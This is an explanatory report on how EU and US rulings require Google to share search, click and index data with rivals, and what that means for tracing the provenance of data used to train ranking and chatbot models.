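# Mandated data sharing and the provenance of AI training data

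## What is a data-sharing remedy, and what does it mean to know where training data came from?

A data-sharing remedy is a legal duty on a dominant firm to give competitors access to data it holds. A statute, a regulator or a court can impose one. The two main examples both require Google to share search data, meaning records of what people typed into Google Search, which results they saw and in what order, and what they clicked or viewed. In September 2025, a US federal court ruled that Google must share some of these records with qualified competitors. In July 2026, the European Commission specified how Google must share them under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which puts extra obligations on large platforms designated as gatekeepers.

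Competitors want the records largely to train models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples. A firm that trains on its own logs can ask its engineers how a record arose and what happened to it afterwards, but a competitor training on logs that Google has filtered and altered mostly has to rely on Google's account.

The word "remedy" fits the American order better than the European one. The American order follows an August 2024 finding that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly. The European decision does not rest on such a finding. Proceedings of this kind clarify how a gatekeeper should carry out an existing duty, and they cannot end in a fine (European Commission, 2026, press release). The difference matters little for the data, since in both cases Google is the supplier and a competitor that obtains the data is a recipient.

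### Why authorities order firms to share data

The case for sharing starts from a feedback loop. A search engine with more users collects more search data, which help it rank results better. Better results attract and keep users, who produce more data. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), called this a "dazzling flywheel of queries and quality" and found the reverse for Google's rivals, who lack the data to answer well and so fail to win the users who would supply them. According to an internal Google document in evidence, every search brings back feedback that "this search result is better than that one".

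Scale matters most for rare queries. According to another Google document, queries that Google sees rarely or only once make up about a third of its query volume and 90% of its distinct queries. An expert compared the distinct phrases that Google and Microsoft's Bing received over seven days and found that 93% went only to Google and 4.8% only to Bing. A witness from DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, testified that most of the queries it receives are relatively new to it. Scale also matters for queries about places and recent events. Someone who types "us open" probably wants golf in June and tennis in September, and an engine with few users may be slow to detect the change.

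The court then found that some of Google's data advantage came from unlawful conduct, because its exclusive contracts with phone makers, carriers and browser developers had steered half of all US queries to Google. The Commission did not need to show this, because the DMA already treats a gatekeeper's search data as a barrier to entry. According to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*, a marketing news site's detailed account of the decision, the Commission also holds that Google's chatbots are better than their rivals at finding web content because of the data Google Search has accumulated.

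It is unclear how much of Google's lead the feedback loop explains. Google argued that the court should first measure how much of its scale came from the unlawful contracts, and the court answered that no precedent required such precision. But the court also found that lawful conduct had played an important part. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) lists search quality, steady innovation and brand recognition among the causes the court accepted. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) welcomed the European plan as a first step but judged that sharing alone was unlikely to open the market much, since Google would keep other advantages, such as the deals that make it the default search engine. The feedback argument is therefore a good reason to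 share search data, but it gives little reason to expect that sharing will be enough. Whether or not sharing opens the market, the question of provenance arises as soon as a recipient trains a model on the data.

### What a recipient trains

Most of these models do narrow jobs inside a search engine. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a set of questions and answers on the decision, lists the main permitted uses of the data. Recipients may use it to improve query understanding (which includes correcting spelling, auto-completing queries and working out what an ambiguous word refers to), retrieval (fetching candidate pages) and ranking (putting those pages in order). They may also use it to decide which websites their index, the database of pages that the engine can return, should cover first. They may not use it to train general-purpose AI models.

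A ranking model learns from clicks which page people preferred for a given query. A general-purpose language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in enormous quantities of text, mainly from public web pages. A web page has an address and often a named author who chose to publish it. A click has neither, at least once Google has removed the identifiers, and the person who clicked was not publishing anything.

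Chatbots combine the two kinds of model. A language model has no information about events after its training data end, and it can make things up. Developers therefore add grounding, in which a search component turns the user's question into a query, retrieves web pages and passes their text to the language model, which bases its answer on them. Under the European scheme, a recipient may use Google's data to improve the search component but not to train the general-purpose model. The rule therefore treats two parts of one product differently, and it may be hard to enforce. PPC Land reports that the contract terms on testing mention chatbot models among those a recipient might train or fine-tune (adjust after their main training) on the data.

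### Provenance, lineage, documentation, quality

Provenance is the record of where data came from, who held them, on what terms, and how their holders changed them. For a piece of training data it comes down to five questions:

- Who produced the record?
- Who has held it since?
- On what legal terms did each of them hold it?
- What did they change or take out?
- Which models did anyone train on it?

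Lineage is the part of provenance that links a batch of data to the models a developer trained on it. Documentation is the written record of provenance, and it can be incomplete or wrong. For example, a recipient could accurately copy a supplier's mistaken description. Data quality is a separate matter. Search data might greatly improve a recipient's rankings even though nobody outside Google can say how the records arose, and a thoroughly documented dataset might be full of fraudulent clicks.

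Some information about where data came from is removed deliberately, through anonymisation. This means altering data and controlling their use so that nobody can identify the people they concern by means reasonably likely to be used. In the European scheme, those people are the users who typed the queries. If anonymisation works, nobody who later receives the data can tell who produced a record. Privacy regulators want this result, but it leaves auditors with less information about the data's origin.

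### One search for "jaguar"

The Commission gives "jaguar" as an example of an ambiguous query, since the word could mean the animal or the car maker. Suppose a student in Ghent types it into Google on a phone, wanting the animal, though only the student knows that for certain. The results page shows an advertisement from a car dealer, then the car maker's site, then an encyclopedia article about the cat. The student taps the article and returns to the results two minutes later.

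Google logs the text of the search, the results and their positions, the tap, the two minutes, the exact time, the IP address and, if the student was signed in, the account. No later version of this record will be more complete. Even so, Google has to infer the reason for the tap and cannot be sure that a person was holding the phone.

Under the European rules, as PPC Land describes them, Google has to filter and alter the log before sharing it. Google uses its own detection methods to remove invalid traffic, meaning queries, views and clicks that come from machines, fraud or spam. It removes the account, IP address, device identifier and time of day, but keeps the date. It checks every query against an allow list of words and other query elements that more than 50 signed-in users have used, and withholds any query that contains something else. "Jaguar" passes. The student's location becomes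 a region of roughly 150,000 to 800,000 people, or just "Belgium" if fewer than 1,000 signed-in users that day shared the same region, language and type of device. The two minutes become one of five time bands. If the student next typed "jaguar habitat", Google may keep the two searches together, because the new query contains the old one. If the student typed "big cats of south america" instead, Google would remove the connection between the searches.

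Google sends the record at least seven days after the search, in a daily batch and in random order. The recipient can see that someone using a phone near Ghent searched for "jaguar" on a certain date, skipped the car maker's result and tapped the encyclopedia's. It knows that Google supplied the record and under which contract, but it doesn't know who searched and may not try to find out. It also can't see the records that Google removed, so it can't check whether Google's filter removed too few false clicks or too many real ones.

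Some of the data Google removes also affects how a recipient should interpret the rest. Google removes the address behind an advertisement but still shares that an advertisement appeared and how people interacted with it. The Commission gives the example of a search for the abbreviation "odm". Suppose 70% of users click a sponsored hockey result, 10% an ordinary hockey link and 20% a link about manufacturers. A recipient with no information about the advertisement would conclude that most people meant manufacturing. Under the final rules, the recipient will see that most clicks went to an advertisement, but not that it was about hockey.

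Next the recipient trains a ranking model, which gives each page a score for each query. In one common method, if the article has score *a* and the car maker's site has score *m*, the model estimates the probability that a user prefers the article as 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *m*)). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead for the article gives about 73%. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the choices people actually made more probable. The student's tap raises the article's score very slightly, while millions of other taps raise or lower scores, and the model keeps no separate record of it. The European contract terms require the recipient to document the models it trains on the data, which preserves lineage at the level of the dataset, and to erase the data after 13 months at most. After that, the recipient may still have a model and a description of its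 training data, but not the records needed to check that description.

Finally, somebody asks a chatbot where jaguars live. The search component retrieves a set of pages, the ranking model puts the encyclopedia article at the top, and the language model writes an answer with a link to it. The reader can follow the link to see where the text came from, but no link leads back to Ghent to show why that page ranked first. Google has the record's history up to the day it was shipped, and the recipient has the history after that, but as far as the published rules go, nobody has both.

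### Where this causes trouble

That split raises four concerns, about documentation, consent, poisoning and audit. A recipient may have to document data that it did not collect and cannot inspect at the source. The student dealt with Google and never with the recipient, so consent is also in question. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports Google's own argument that the search-data requirements lack adequate safeguards, user knowledge and consent. Poisoning means planting false or manipulated records in training data to change how a model behaves. Someone who faked enough searches and clicks on Google might shift the rankings of every recipient at once. In an audit, an examiner who wants to know why a model favours one page has to work back from the weights to records that the recipient may already have erased.

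Little data has yet moved under these orders. Google had run its own licensing programme in Europe since March 2024, but by the July decision it had attracted one licensee, which had acquired only a small sample. The Commission gave Google until November 2026 to finalise the new dataset and until January 2027 to settle the price, and Law Society Gazette's *Google must act on EU DMA guidance* (2026) gives January 2027 as the date from which sharing must start. Google challenged the decision in court in Luxembourg on 29 September and, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026), asked the judges to suspend it in the meantime. In the United States both sides have appealed, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they jointly asked the appeals court to hear argument as soon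 as 9 December.

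## What must Google share under the EU's Digital Markets Act?

The European duty comes from Article 6(11) of the DMA, which requires a gatekeeper with an online search engine to give rival search engines, at their request, access to "ranking, query, click and view data in relation to free and paid search". The gatekeeper must offer fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms and anonymise any query, click or view data that count as personal. Under the law's preamble, anonymisation should protect users "without substantially degrading the quality or usefulness of the data". Google and the Commission have disagreed since 2023 about how to protect users while keeping the data useful.

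### Google's first offer

The duty took effect on 7 March 2024. Google opened its European Search Dataset Licensing Program the day before, and an early version of Google's programme page gives 1 April as the date of the first dataset. Licensees received totals and averages, not records of individual searches. For each query, they got the text, the country, usually the type of device, and how many times people had searched for it. For each ordinary result, they got the web address, the average rank, and the number of views and clicks. Google released each quarter's figures three months after the quarter ended, so the data were on average four and a half months old. PPC Land reports that one quarter's file for the whole European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) had around 30 billion rows.

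Google included a query in the file only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. It then released the figures for a result only if at least five signed-in users had seen it in the same country, on the same type of device, during the quarter. If too few had, Google merged the device types, then the countries, and released a figure for the whole area if that met the threshold.

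The 30-user rule caused most of the data loss, because people phrase their searches in so many ways that 80 to 90% of unique queries over 13 months come from a single user. By Google's figures, its two rules together removed 90 to 100% of unique queries but only 30 to 40% of query volume, since a small number of popular queries account for most searches. (The ranges are wide because the Commission blacked out the exact numbers.) But rivals already handle popular queries well. *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors* gives "weather zürich tomorrow" as an example of a query for which other search engines don't need Google's help. Ted, who wrote it, is an outside privacy specialist whom the Commission paid to help design its alternative, and so has a stake in the comparison, though the removal figures come from Google.

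Google also charged between €1.50 and €9 per thousand queries, or as much as €9.9 million for a full quarter. It limited access to three years and excluded chatbots. A free sample of 1,000 rows contained just 58 different queries. The programme gained only one licensee in more than two years. That shows it failed to attract rivals, but not how much of the failure was due to the anonymisation, the price, the age of the data or the missing fields. The Commission decided to change all four.

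### How the Commission wrote the new rules

The Commission opened specification proceedings on 27 January 2026 and had six months under the DMA to finish them. It published draft measures in April, received more than 140 responses, and adopted Implementing Decision C(2026) 5091 on 16 July. The reasoning runs to more than 300 pages, and an annex lists the measures in numbered paragraphs.

Google wanted more time for the anonymisation rules. In May it asked the European Commission to leave them out of the decision. In June it proposed 60 days of development with an advisory panel, followed by 30 days of independent testing. The Commission refused, saying that the law allows no extension and that reopening the case later just to gain time would be an abuse of procedure. But it plans to review the measures every two years and can reopen the case sooner if the facts change, for instance if independent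 tests show that the anonymisation is weaker than it thought.

The consultation responses need to be treated with some caution as evidence. Google had shared criticism of the draft with more than 60 outside parties, including academics, think tanks and trade associations. At least 30 of them then contacted the Commission, mostly with similar views. Google confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part. The Commission says it judged every response on its merits.

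### Who can receive the data

Any company that provides an online search engine in the EU can apply, even if the search engine is part of a broader service. This includes companies whose chatbots search the web. Google had argued that chatbots are virtual assistants, not search engines, partly because people also use them for other purposes and partly because, it said, they can't handle searches where someone types a website's name to reach it. The Commission answered that the legal definition covers any service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject, whatever form the answer takes. It added that chatbots do link to websites when users ask, and that their search component crawls, indexes, retrieves and ranks pages as an ordinary search engine does.

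An applicant must have averaged at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year. It must also have offered search there for two consecutive years or, if it is less than two years old, have raised more than €50 million. Google can turn down a company that is under EU sanctions or controlled by a foreign state that poses a serious cybersecurity or data protection risk. It can also refuse if the data would leave the European Economic Area for a place without equivalent protection. An applicant that passes these checks still needs a favourable report from an independent auditor before it receives the full dataset.

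The largest chatbots easily meet the user threshold. ChatGPT, for example, has a declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission concedes that the threshold excludes some newcomers, but suggests that they might benefit indirectly by buying better search results from a company that receives Google's data. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, a legal commentary on the measures, objects to letting Google decide whether a foreign state controls an applicant. Governments normally make such judgments when they screen foreign investments, with help from intelligence services and diplomats. Google has neither, and it competes with the companies it is screening. The closed list of grounds limits how far Google can abuse this role, but whether a foreign state controls a company can still be open to argument.

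### What the records contain

The Commission starts from parity, meaning that Google must share the ranking, query, click and view data it collects to improve its own search engine, subject to anonymisation and technical limits. Google objected that Article 6(11) does not mention parity, and that such detailed data would let rivals copy the output of its algorithms and benefit from its investment for free. The Commission replied that the article covers whole categories of data and gives no basis for sharing only part of them, apart from the need to anonymise. The Commission does not require Google to share its algorithms.

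The table compares the old dataset with the new one, following PPC Land's account.

| | Google's programme of 2024 | The decision of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Totals and averages for each query and result | A separate record for each search |
| Query | Text, country, usually device type | Text as typed and as later changed, type of change, region, language, device type |
| Views | Number of times users saw a result | Every result and feature on the page, with its format and type |
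| Clicks | Number of clicks | Order and duration of clicks, returns to the results page, viewing time, hovering, scrolling, swiping |
| Ranking | Average rank over three months | Position of each item on the page and the items around it |
| Delivery | Quarterly, on average 4.5 months old | Daily, at least seven days old |
| Length of access | Up to three years | Up to five years, as the recipient chooses |

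The change from aggregated data to separate records probably matters most for training. Separate records show which results appeared together on a page, which a three-month average does not. Nearly all the potential recipients told the Commission that aggregated data was far less useful for training. Daily batches also make it easier for a recipient to record which days' data went into which model.

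Google must now also share data on searches made with Google Lens and Circle to Search, which let people search with an image or by circling something on the screen, and in AI Mode, its conversational form of search. The data already included searches that produced an AI Overview, the generated summary above the results. The Commission also considers the Gemini chatbot a way to access Google Search, but it left the terms for sharing Gemini's data to later talks. The amount of search data left out could become large as more people search by chatting.

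The draft measures called for Google to share data daily, in close to real time. The final version requires Google to share data as quickly as it does for its own use, as far as technically feasible, but with a minimum delay of seven days for processing and anonymisation. The delay also makes it hard for recipients to use the dataset in place of a live search engine, and the contract terms let Google forbid them from serving results directly from the dataset.

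Google may charge recipients the additional cost of preparing, storing and delivering the data, plus a return no higher than its average cost of capital. It may add a further margin only for very large recipients, or if it shows that its own use of the data doesn't cover the cost of collecting it.

### Four steps before a record leaves Google

The Commission's method protects only the people who type queries. If someone searches for the footballer Kylian Mbappé, his name may stay in the record as long as nobody can tell who searched for it. The method is meant to reduce the risk of re-identification to a low level, and the Commission relies on contracts and audits to deal with the remaining risk.

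Ted describes a real search session that makes a good test. Ted typed "grand prix", looked at the results for less than two seconds and clicked on nothing, because Ted wanted results about chess, not motor racing. The next query was "grand prix attack", the name of a chess opening. Ted clicked on a chess.com page and came back after 1.5 seconds, then clicked on a Reddit page and came back after 37.8 seconds, and finally clicked on a video and didn't return. Suppose a chess player in Cork does exactly the same on a laptop, in English, while signed in to Google.

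**Attribute removal.** Google first deletes the player's identifiers and the time of day, as it did for the student in Ghent. It deletes the time because anyone with another log of the same person's activity could match the two logs by their timestamps. It also deletes measurements of the player's screen, because an unusual combination of window size and scrolling distance can single out one device. The April draft would have kept the timestamps and measurements, at least in a coarser form.

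Some of these deletions also remove information about how the user searched. Google drops the access point and the input format, so a recipient can't tell whether someone typed a query on the website or spoke it to a phone. It replaces images with a placeholder and shares only the first query of a session in AI Mode. It also removes the addresses of advertisements and any results that draw on the user's account, such as directions from home.

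At this stage the Cork player's two searches become separate records, and nothing shows that the same person made both. Ted considers this the most important step, but also one that disadvantages Google's rivals, because they can't study full search sessions as Google can.

**Query suppression.** Next, Google checks the text itself in two ways. Every month, it maintains the allow list by going through 13 months of queries from signed-in users in the European Economic Area. Software first picks out full names, street addresses, phone numbers, bank account numbers and similar items, treating each as one unit, and then splits the remaining text into words. The Commission calls both these units and the single words entities. An entity that passes the 50-user threshold stays on the list for five years.

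The Commission gives the example "john doe 200 wetstraat brussel 04 12 34 56 78 communications department". This contains five entities: a full name, an address, a phone number and the words "communications" and "department". For the query to pass, more than 50 users must have searched for the full name, and likewise for the address and the phone number. Searches for "john" alone don't count. Most private people's names should therefore fail if the software recognises them as names, though a celebrity's name passes easily.

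The other check is on query length, because very long queries are often text pasted in by accident and tend to reveal more. Google calculates the limit for each language as the length below which 95% of unique queries from 2025 fall. For English, the limit is between 50 and 75 characters.

In symbols, let *u*(*e*) be the number of signed-in users who have used an entity *e*, and let *L* be the length limit for the language. A query *q* then passes if

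*u*(*e*) > 50 for every entity *e* in *q*, and length(*q*) < *L*.

Google's own rule applied the threshold *u*(*q*) ≥ 30 to the whole query. The new threshold is higher but far easier to meet, because a query nobody has typed before can consist entirely of common words.

"Grand prix" and "grand prix attack" both pass, since each word is common and the longer query has only 17 characters. If the player had added an opponent's unusual username, Google would withhold the record. It would also withhold "is the grand prix attack any good against the sicilian defence for beginners" because, at 76 characters, it is too long, even though every word is common. If Google corrects a spelling mistake, it tests the corrected query first. If only the original contains something rare, Google drops the original wording and keeps the rest of the record.

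This step can miss very revealing queries made up of common words. Someone could describe their job, town and illness in 40 characters without using a rare word. Google raised this objection, and the Wolters Kluwer commentary notes that a globally unique combination of allowed words would still get through. The Commission answered that the list works on names and addresses as well as single words, and that the other steps make it hard to connect such a query with a person. That answer depends heavily on the next step.

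Google generalises the player's location to the region around Cork if at least 1,000 signed-in users shared that region, language and device type that day, and otherwise to Ireland. If Ireland also had fewer than 1,000 signed-in users with that language and device type that day, Google withholds the record. English-language searches on computers around Cork should easily meet the regional threshold. Someone searching in Estonian on a tablet there would probably appear only as a user in Ireland, or not at all.

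This is a form of k-anonymity, the rule that at least *k* people must share each combination of identifying attributes. Here *k* is 1,000, up from 50 in the April draft. At least 1,000 people share the player's language, region and type of device, but not the query, which may well be unique. The group hides who typed the query only if the text itself doesn't reveal it. The Commission says that 95% of users will be in much larger groups, of at least 29,000, while Ted puts the figure at 25,000.

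The Commission turned down requests for very fine location data, so the regions are large and often don't separate a city from the countryside around it. Slides from the Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026) describe a more precise method, which divides the map into 100-metre squares and merges neighbouring squares until each merged area contains at least 1,000 users. In a city, this could separate one neighbourhood from the next, which would help with searches for restaurants or shops.

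Google sets the five time bands separately within each group, so that each band contains about a fifth of the values. The player's 1.5 seconds and 37.8 seconds should end up in different bands, so a recipient can still see that the player spent longer on the Reddit page.

**Mini-sessions.** Finally, Google restores a few of the connections that it cut in the first step. It links two consecutive queries if the second contains the first or if the user reached the second by clicking on a suggestion such as "Did you mean". For example, "grand prix attack" contains "grand prix", so the two records receive the same random identifier, and the location and device of the later record replace those of the earlier one. The linked queries form a mini-session, which can hold at most three queries and can't overlap with another.

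The reasoning is that linking the queries in such a chain adds little risk, because the last one usually reveals everything the earlier ones did. The link is very useful here because it tells the recipient that someone who typed "grand prix" wanted chess, which neither record would have shown by itself.

### How much survives

The 50-user rule removes between 10 and 20% of unique queries, compared with 90 to 100% under Google's 30-user rule. It keeps more queries because it counts entities instead of whole queries. Doubling the threshold to 100 users would remove less than 10 percentage points more, so the exact threshold makes little difference. The Commission rejected Google's late alternative, which would have replaced rare queries with similar common ones.

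The total loss will be somewhat higher than 10 to 20%, because that figure covers only the 50-user rule. The length limit is set to remove about 5% of unique queries, though some of those would also fail the 50-user rule, and the group rule removes some searches in less common languages. The remaining records also lose their exact times and most of their connections to other searches, which the figure doesn't count.

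Recipients will get some help judging what is missing. Every quarter, Google must tell them which software it used to detect personal data, how well that software performed, and what share of queries each measure removed or altered.

### The timetable and the court challenge

The decision is legally binding, according to the European Commission's press release *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), which also covers the search data. To prepare for the start in January 2027, Google had to publish information for applicants by the end of August 2026 and provide template licences in September. Google would offer the licence agreement from 17 September and data samples from 16 November, according to its current programme page.

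There are three samples. Sample A is a free file of 1,000 rows. Sample B contains up to 10 million artificial queries, which should let engineers test their systems but contain no new information about real users. Sample C is 5% of the real dataset, and an applicant needs the auditor's report before it can buy access. Google must settle the price by January. After that, it has ten days to give access to any company that signs a licence and accepts the price.

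The Wolters Kluwer commentary predicts delays. Google has good reason to be slow, because it will earn very little from this dataset and will strengthen its competitors by sharing it. A company that licenses its patents, by contrast, usually wants more licensees because each one pays. The January deadline can slip if the Commission rejects Google's pricing method, and the measures don't provide for temporary access in the meantime. They also don't require an independent auditor to check Google's costs, although PPC Land notes that the Commission itself may audit them.

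Less is publicly known about what happens if Google or a recipient breaks the rules. The decision covers refusing, suspending and ending access, as well as financial penalties, but the copy PPC Land worked from ends at recital 1,130, before those provisions. During the proceedings, Google asked for the right to cut off recipients that copy its results or seriously breach their contracts, and to seek damages. The Commission can order an extra audit if it suspects that a recipient is breaking the rules, and it can exempt Google from sharing with a particular company for public security reasons. If Google fails to comply, the Commission would have to open a separate case, in which the DMA allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. It has already fined Google €890 million under another part of Article 6.

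Google's court challenge of 29 September could still change these requirements. The News International's *Google challenges EU orders to open android and search data to rivals* (2026) reports that Google went to the General Court to challenge both July decisions, on search data and on Android. Google is likely to repeat the complaints recorded in the Commission's text that the measures amount to expropriation, that gaps in the case file harmed its defence, and that the investigation favoured its competitors.

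A challenge in the EU courts doesn't automatically suspend a decision, so Google requested a suspension separately. Press coverage in October 2026 showed no ruling on that request. To succeed, Google has to convince the court that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the main judgment. Its strongest argument may be that a later victory could end the sharing but couldn't undo what recipients had already learned from the data. Unless the court grants the request, the January date stands while the main case continues.

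## What must Google share under the US search judgment?

The American order comes from *United States v. Google*, which the Justice Department and 11 states brought in October 2020. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had monopolies in general web search and in the text advertisements that appear with search results. In his September 2025 opinion on remedies, he decided to require data sharing, among other measures, but declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop all payments for distribution.

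The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) settled the two sides' disputes over the wording of the order. The judge signed it on 5 December, and it took effect on 3 February 2026. It lasts six years unless the court changes the term.

The European Commission started from parity, while the American court asked what remedy the evidence justified for Google's unlawful conduct. The court therefore required Google to share a smaller set of user data than in Europe, but also data about its index, which Article 6(11) of the DMA doesn't cover.

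### Data about web pages

Within 30 days of a competitor's certification, Google must provide the following for every page in the index behind Google Search:

- an identifier, and a note of which pages Google considers duplicates
- the web address that belongs to each identifier
- the times when Google first saw the address and last crawled it
- a spam score
- a flag for the type of device

For the encyclopedia article about jaguars, a recipient of the list would learn the address, how long Google has known about it, how recently Google visited it and whether Google suspects it is spam. The list doesn't include the text of pages or their rankings, so the recipient would still have to fetch the article itself. The data should help it choose which pages to fetch and avoid duplicates and junk.

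These records are much easier to trace than clicks, because anyone can visit the address and look at the page. The spam score is an exception, because Google calculates it and the judgment does not require Google to disclose how. A recipient that filters its index by this score relies on Google's assessment of spam without being able to check it.

Google probably has to give each competitor only one snapshot of the data, since the judgment ties the release to certification and sets no schedule for updates. But the judgment doesn't include the term "one-time", and it is unclear whether a competitor that renews its certification can ask for a new copy.

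### Data about searches

Google must also share the user data it used to build or operate two of its systems, Glue and RankEmbed, including the data it used to train RankEmbed. Glue is a statistical model based on how people interact with the results page, and RankEmbed is a machine-learning model that helps rank pages.

The judgment defines user data as anything a search engine can collect automatically from the devices of users in the United States, so it excludes the student in Ghent and the chess player in Cork. The definition expressly includes rare and local queries. Unlike the European annex, the judgment does not list data fields, so whether a recipient will see the order of someone's clicks, for example, depends on what Google used in the two systems and what the privacy safeguards remove.

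Google has to release the data at least twice during the six years. The court will set the number and frequency, and any cap must take into account how useful the data remain after anonymisation. European recipients, by contrast, will get a new batch every day. A model could learn a lot from two releases about how people phrase unusual queries, but they couldn't keep it up to date with the news. Recipients would at least find lineage easier to trace, because they would have only a few batches to match to their models.

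Google must explain each dataset well enough for competitors to understand its contents. The explanation must cover any sampling and any anonymisation technique. The plaintiffs can restrict it to protect privacy or security, so competitors may get only a vague account of the anonymisation if a detailed one would help someone undo it.

### What the court left out

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to order the sharing of advertising data, explaining in its opinion that the plaintiffs hadn't offered enough evidence of how those data would increase competition in search advertising. It also limited the index data to pages crawled from the web, which excludes Google's separate indexes for images, videos and other specialised content.

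The user-data duty doesn't cover algorithms, ranking signals or "post-trained LLMs" (large language models that a developer has adjusted after their main training). The judgment also has no separate category for user data that trained Google's generative models. The duty covers such data only if Google also used it for Glue or RankEmbed.

Narrow datasets that Google releases rarely, and only after anonymisation, could be of little use, as its heavily filtered first European dataset suggests. Tech Policy Press' *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* argues that sharing could increase competition within six years, but only with fresh data, flexible licences and prices based on cost. The judgment sets the price at marginal cost, the extra cost of supplying one more unit, but how fresh the data will be depends on decisions not yet made.

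The court wanted the data to help competitors improve their quality while they develop their own products, but it didn't set out to give them everything Google has. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026) stresses that the remedies will need technical expertise and robust monitoring to be effective. That seems right, because the choice of safeguards could affect the value of the user data as much as the court's choice of datasets.

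### Who can receive the data

Only a "qualified competitor" can receive the data. It must be an actual or potential provider of a general search engine, search text advertising or a generative AI product in the United States. A generative AI product counts if one of its main functions is answering questions on a wide variety of topics. The plaintiffs' proposed definition lacked this condition and would have covered AI features in products such as Gmail and Google Photos.

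The company must also meet data security standards, agree to regular security and privacy audits, and pose no risk to national security. It must show a plan to invest and compete in, or with, the markets for general search or search text advertising. There is no minimum number of users, so a start-up that couldn't meet Europe's threshold of 50,000 might qualify. The plaintiffs decide which companies qualify after consulting a committee of experts. Google can object but, unlike in Europe, doesn't screen its competitors for foreign control.

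At a hearing in October 2025, according to Courthouse News, Justice Department lawyer David Dahlquist urged the judge not to place too many limits on who could qualify. Google wanted competitors to renew their certification every year, warning that a company might obtain the data and then abandon its plan to compete. The plaintiffs called this red tape and preferred to audit companies that aroused suspicion. The judge sided with Google, reasoning that by the time anyone had a reason to start an audit, users might already have been harmed. He expected established competitors such as Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to renew easily.

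A company would also badly want to hide its plan to compete from Google. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026), dated 29 May, addresses this problem. Google had asked for its outside lawyers to see every applicant's plan automatically, while one group of states wanted to keep the plans from everyone associated with Google unless the judge ordered disclosure after a private review. Under the judge's compromise, Google may seek the information behind a recommendation only if it believes in good faith that it needs the information to decide whether to object, and the judge will resolve disputes about access to a plan.

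### What the Technical Committee does

The committee of experts, called the Technical Committee, has five members. The Justice Department, a group of states and Google each choose one, and a majority of those three choose the other two. Google pays for the committee's work. Members can interview Google's employees, inspect its documents and study its source code.

The committee advises on most questions about the data but doesn't decide them. The plaintiffs choose the privacy and security safeguards after consulting it, and Google then has up to six months to put them in place. The court sets the number of user-data releases. The plaintiffs and the committee write the template licence, with Google's input, and submit it to the court. The committee has more direct power over recipients, since it audits them and can permit them to share or sell the data. The audits cover security and privacy,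 but the judgment doesn't expressly require the committee to check which models a recipient has trained.

The judgment called for all five committee members within 60 days, but setting up the committee took longer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) records that the first three members were fully at work only on 30 March and proposed the other two on 1 May. At that point the committee hadn't begun its detailed evaluation of privacy safeguards, and the plaintiffs expected data to reach competitors in "late fall 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest". The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) and Google said in a joint status report in August that the parties were still negotiating legal protection for the committee's staff.

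### The fight over resale

On data, the parties disagreed most sharply about whether the licence should let competitors sell or share it. Google (2025) argued in its brief that this would defeat the purpose of the remedy and violate users' privacy. The plaintiffs replied that a ban would restrict competitors before anyone knew who they were or what they might invent. For instance, a search engine might want to share the data with an AI company in a joint venture.

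The plaintiffs' lawyer couldn't name a case in which a competitor should be free simply to sell the data when the judge pressed for one, but the judge accepted the joint-venture argument. The licence must therefore prohibit recipients from sharing or selling the datasets unless the Technical Committee or the court authorises it. The judge was concerned that, even after anonymisation, the user data would probably contain "highly sensitive information about individual users".

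Some search engines sell their results to other companies, including AI developers. The plaintiffs feared that the ban would force such a search engine to keep a second copy of its systems, free of Google's data, or give up that business. The judge answered that a recipient may sell its own search results and the data about them, even if Google's data helped to produce them. A chatbot developer could therefore buy results shaped by Google's data without becoming a qualified competitor or signing the licence. The judgment doesn't require the seller to tell the buyer that Google's data was used, so the record of where the results came from could easily end with the sale.

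### May recipients train general-purpose models?

The judgment does not explicitly allow or forbid training AI models on the shared data. Recipients may use the data only to serve users through a general search engine, search text advertisements or a generative AI product. This restricts the kind of product a company can offer, unlike the European rules, which restrict the kind of model it can train.

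The plaintiffs worried that "serving users" might mean only showing them results. The judge rejected that reading and said recipients can also use the data to improve algorithms or products, as long as the final purpose is a competitive product in the relevant markets. So an AI company could probably train the language model behind its chatbot on the data if the aim was to answer users' questions better.

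Besides sharing data, Google must offer qualified competitors live search results under five-year licences, for at most 40% of their US queries in the first year and a falling share after that. In a footnote to the opinion, the judge agreed with Google that competitors shouldn't use these results to train large language models. But he described the live results as a temporary bridge, and left it to other remedies, including data sharing, to help competitors build their own search technology. The footnote is therefore weak evidence against training on the shared datasets. The judge had considered language-model training and stated a limit for live results, but the judgment contains no similar limit for the shared data.

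The judgment is harder to apply to a model with several uses. A company might train one model on the data, use it in a qualifying chatbot and also sell access to it for writing software or processing insurance claims. The word "exclusive" suggests that the company couldn't train the model partly for those other purposes. It is less clear whether the company could train it only for the chatbot and find another use later. The ban on sharing and selling applies to "the datasets" and doesn't mention models trained on them. The template licence, which the judgment made due by 3 August 2026, could settle the point.

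The two sets of rules differ on several uses:

| | European decision | US judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Improving search and ranking | Allowed | Allowed |
| Training general-purpose models | Forbidden | No express rule; probably allowed for a qualifying chatbot |
| Serving results directly from the data | Google can forbid it | Allowed |
| Keeping the data | 13 months at most | No time limit in the judgment |
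| Documenting models trained on the data | Required | No express requirement |

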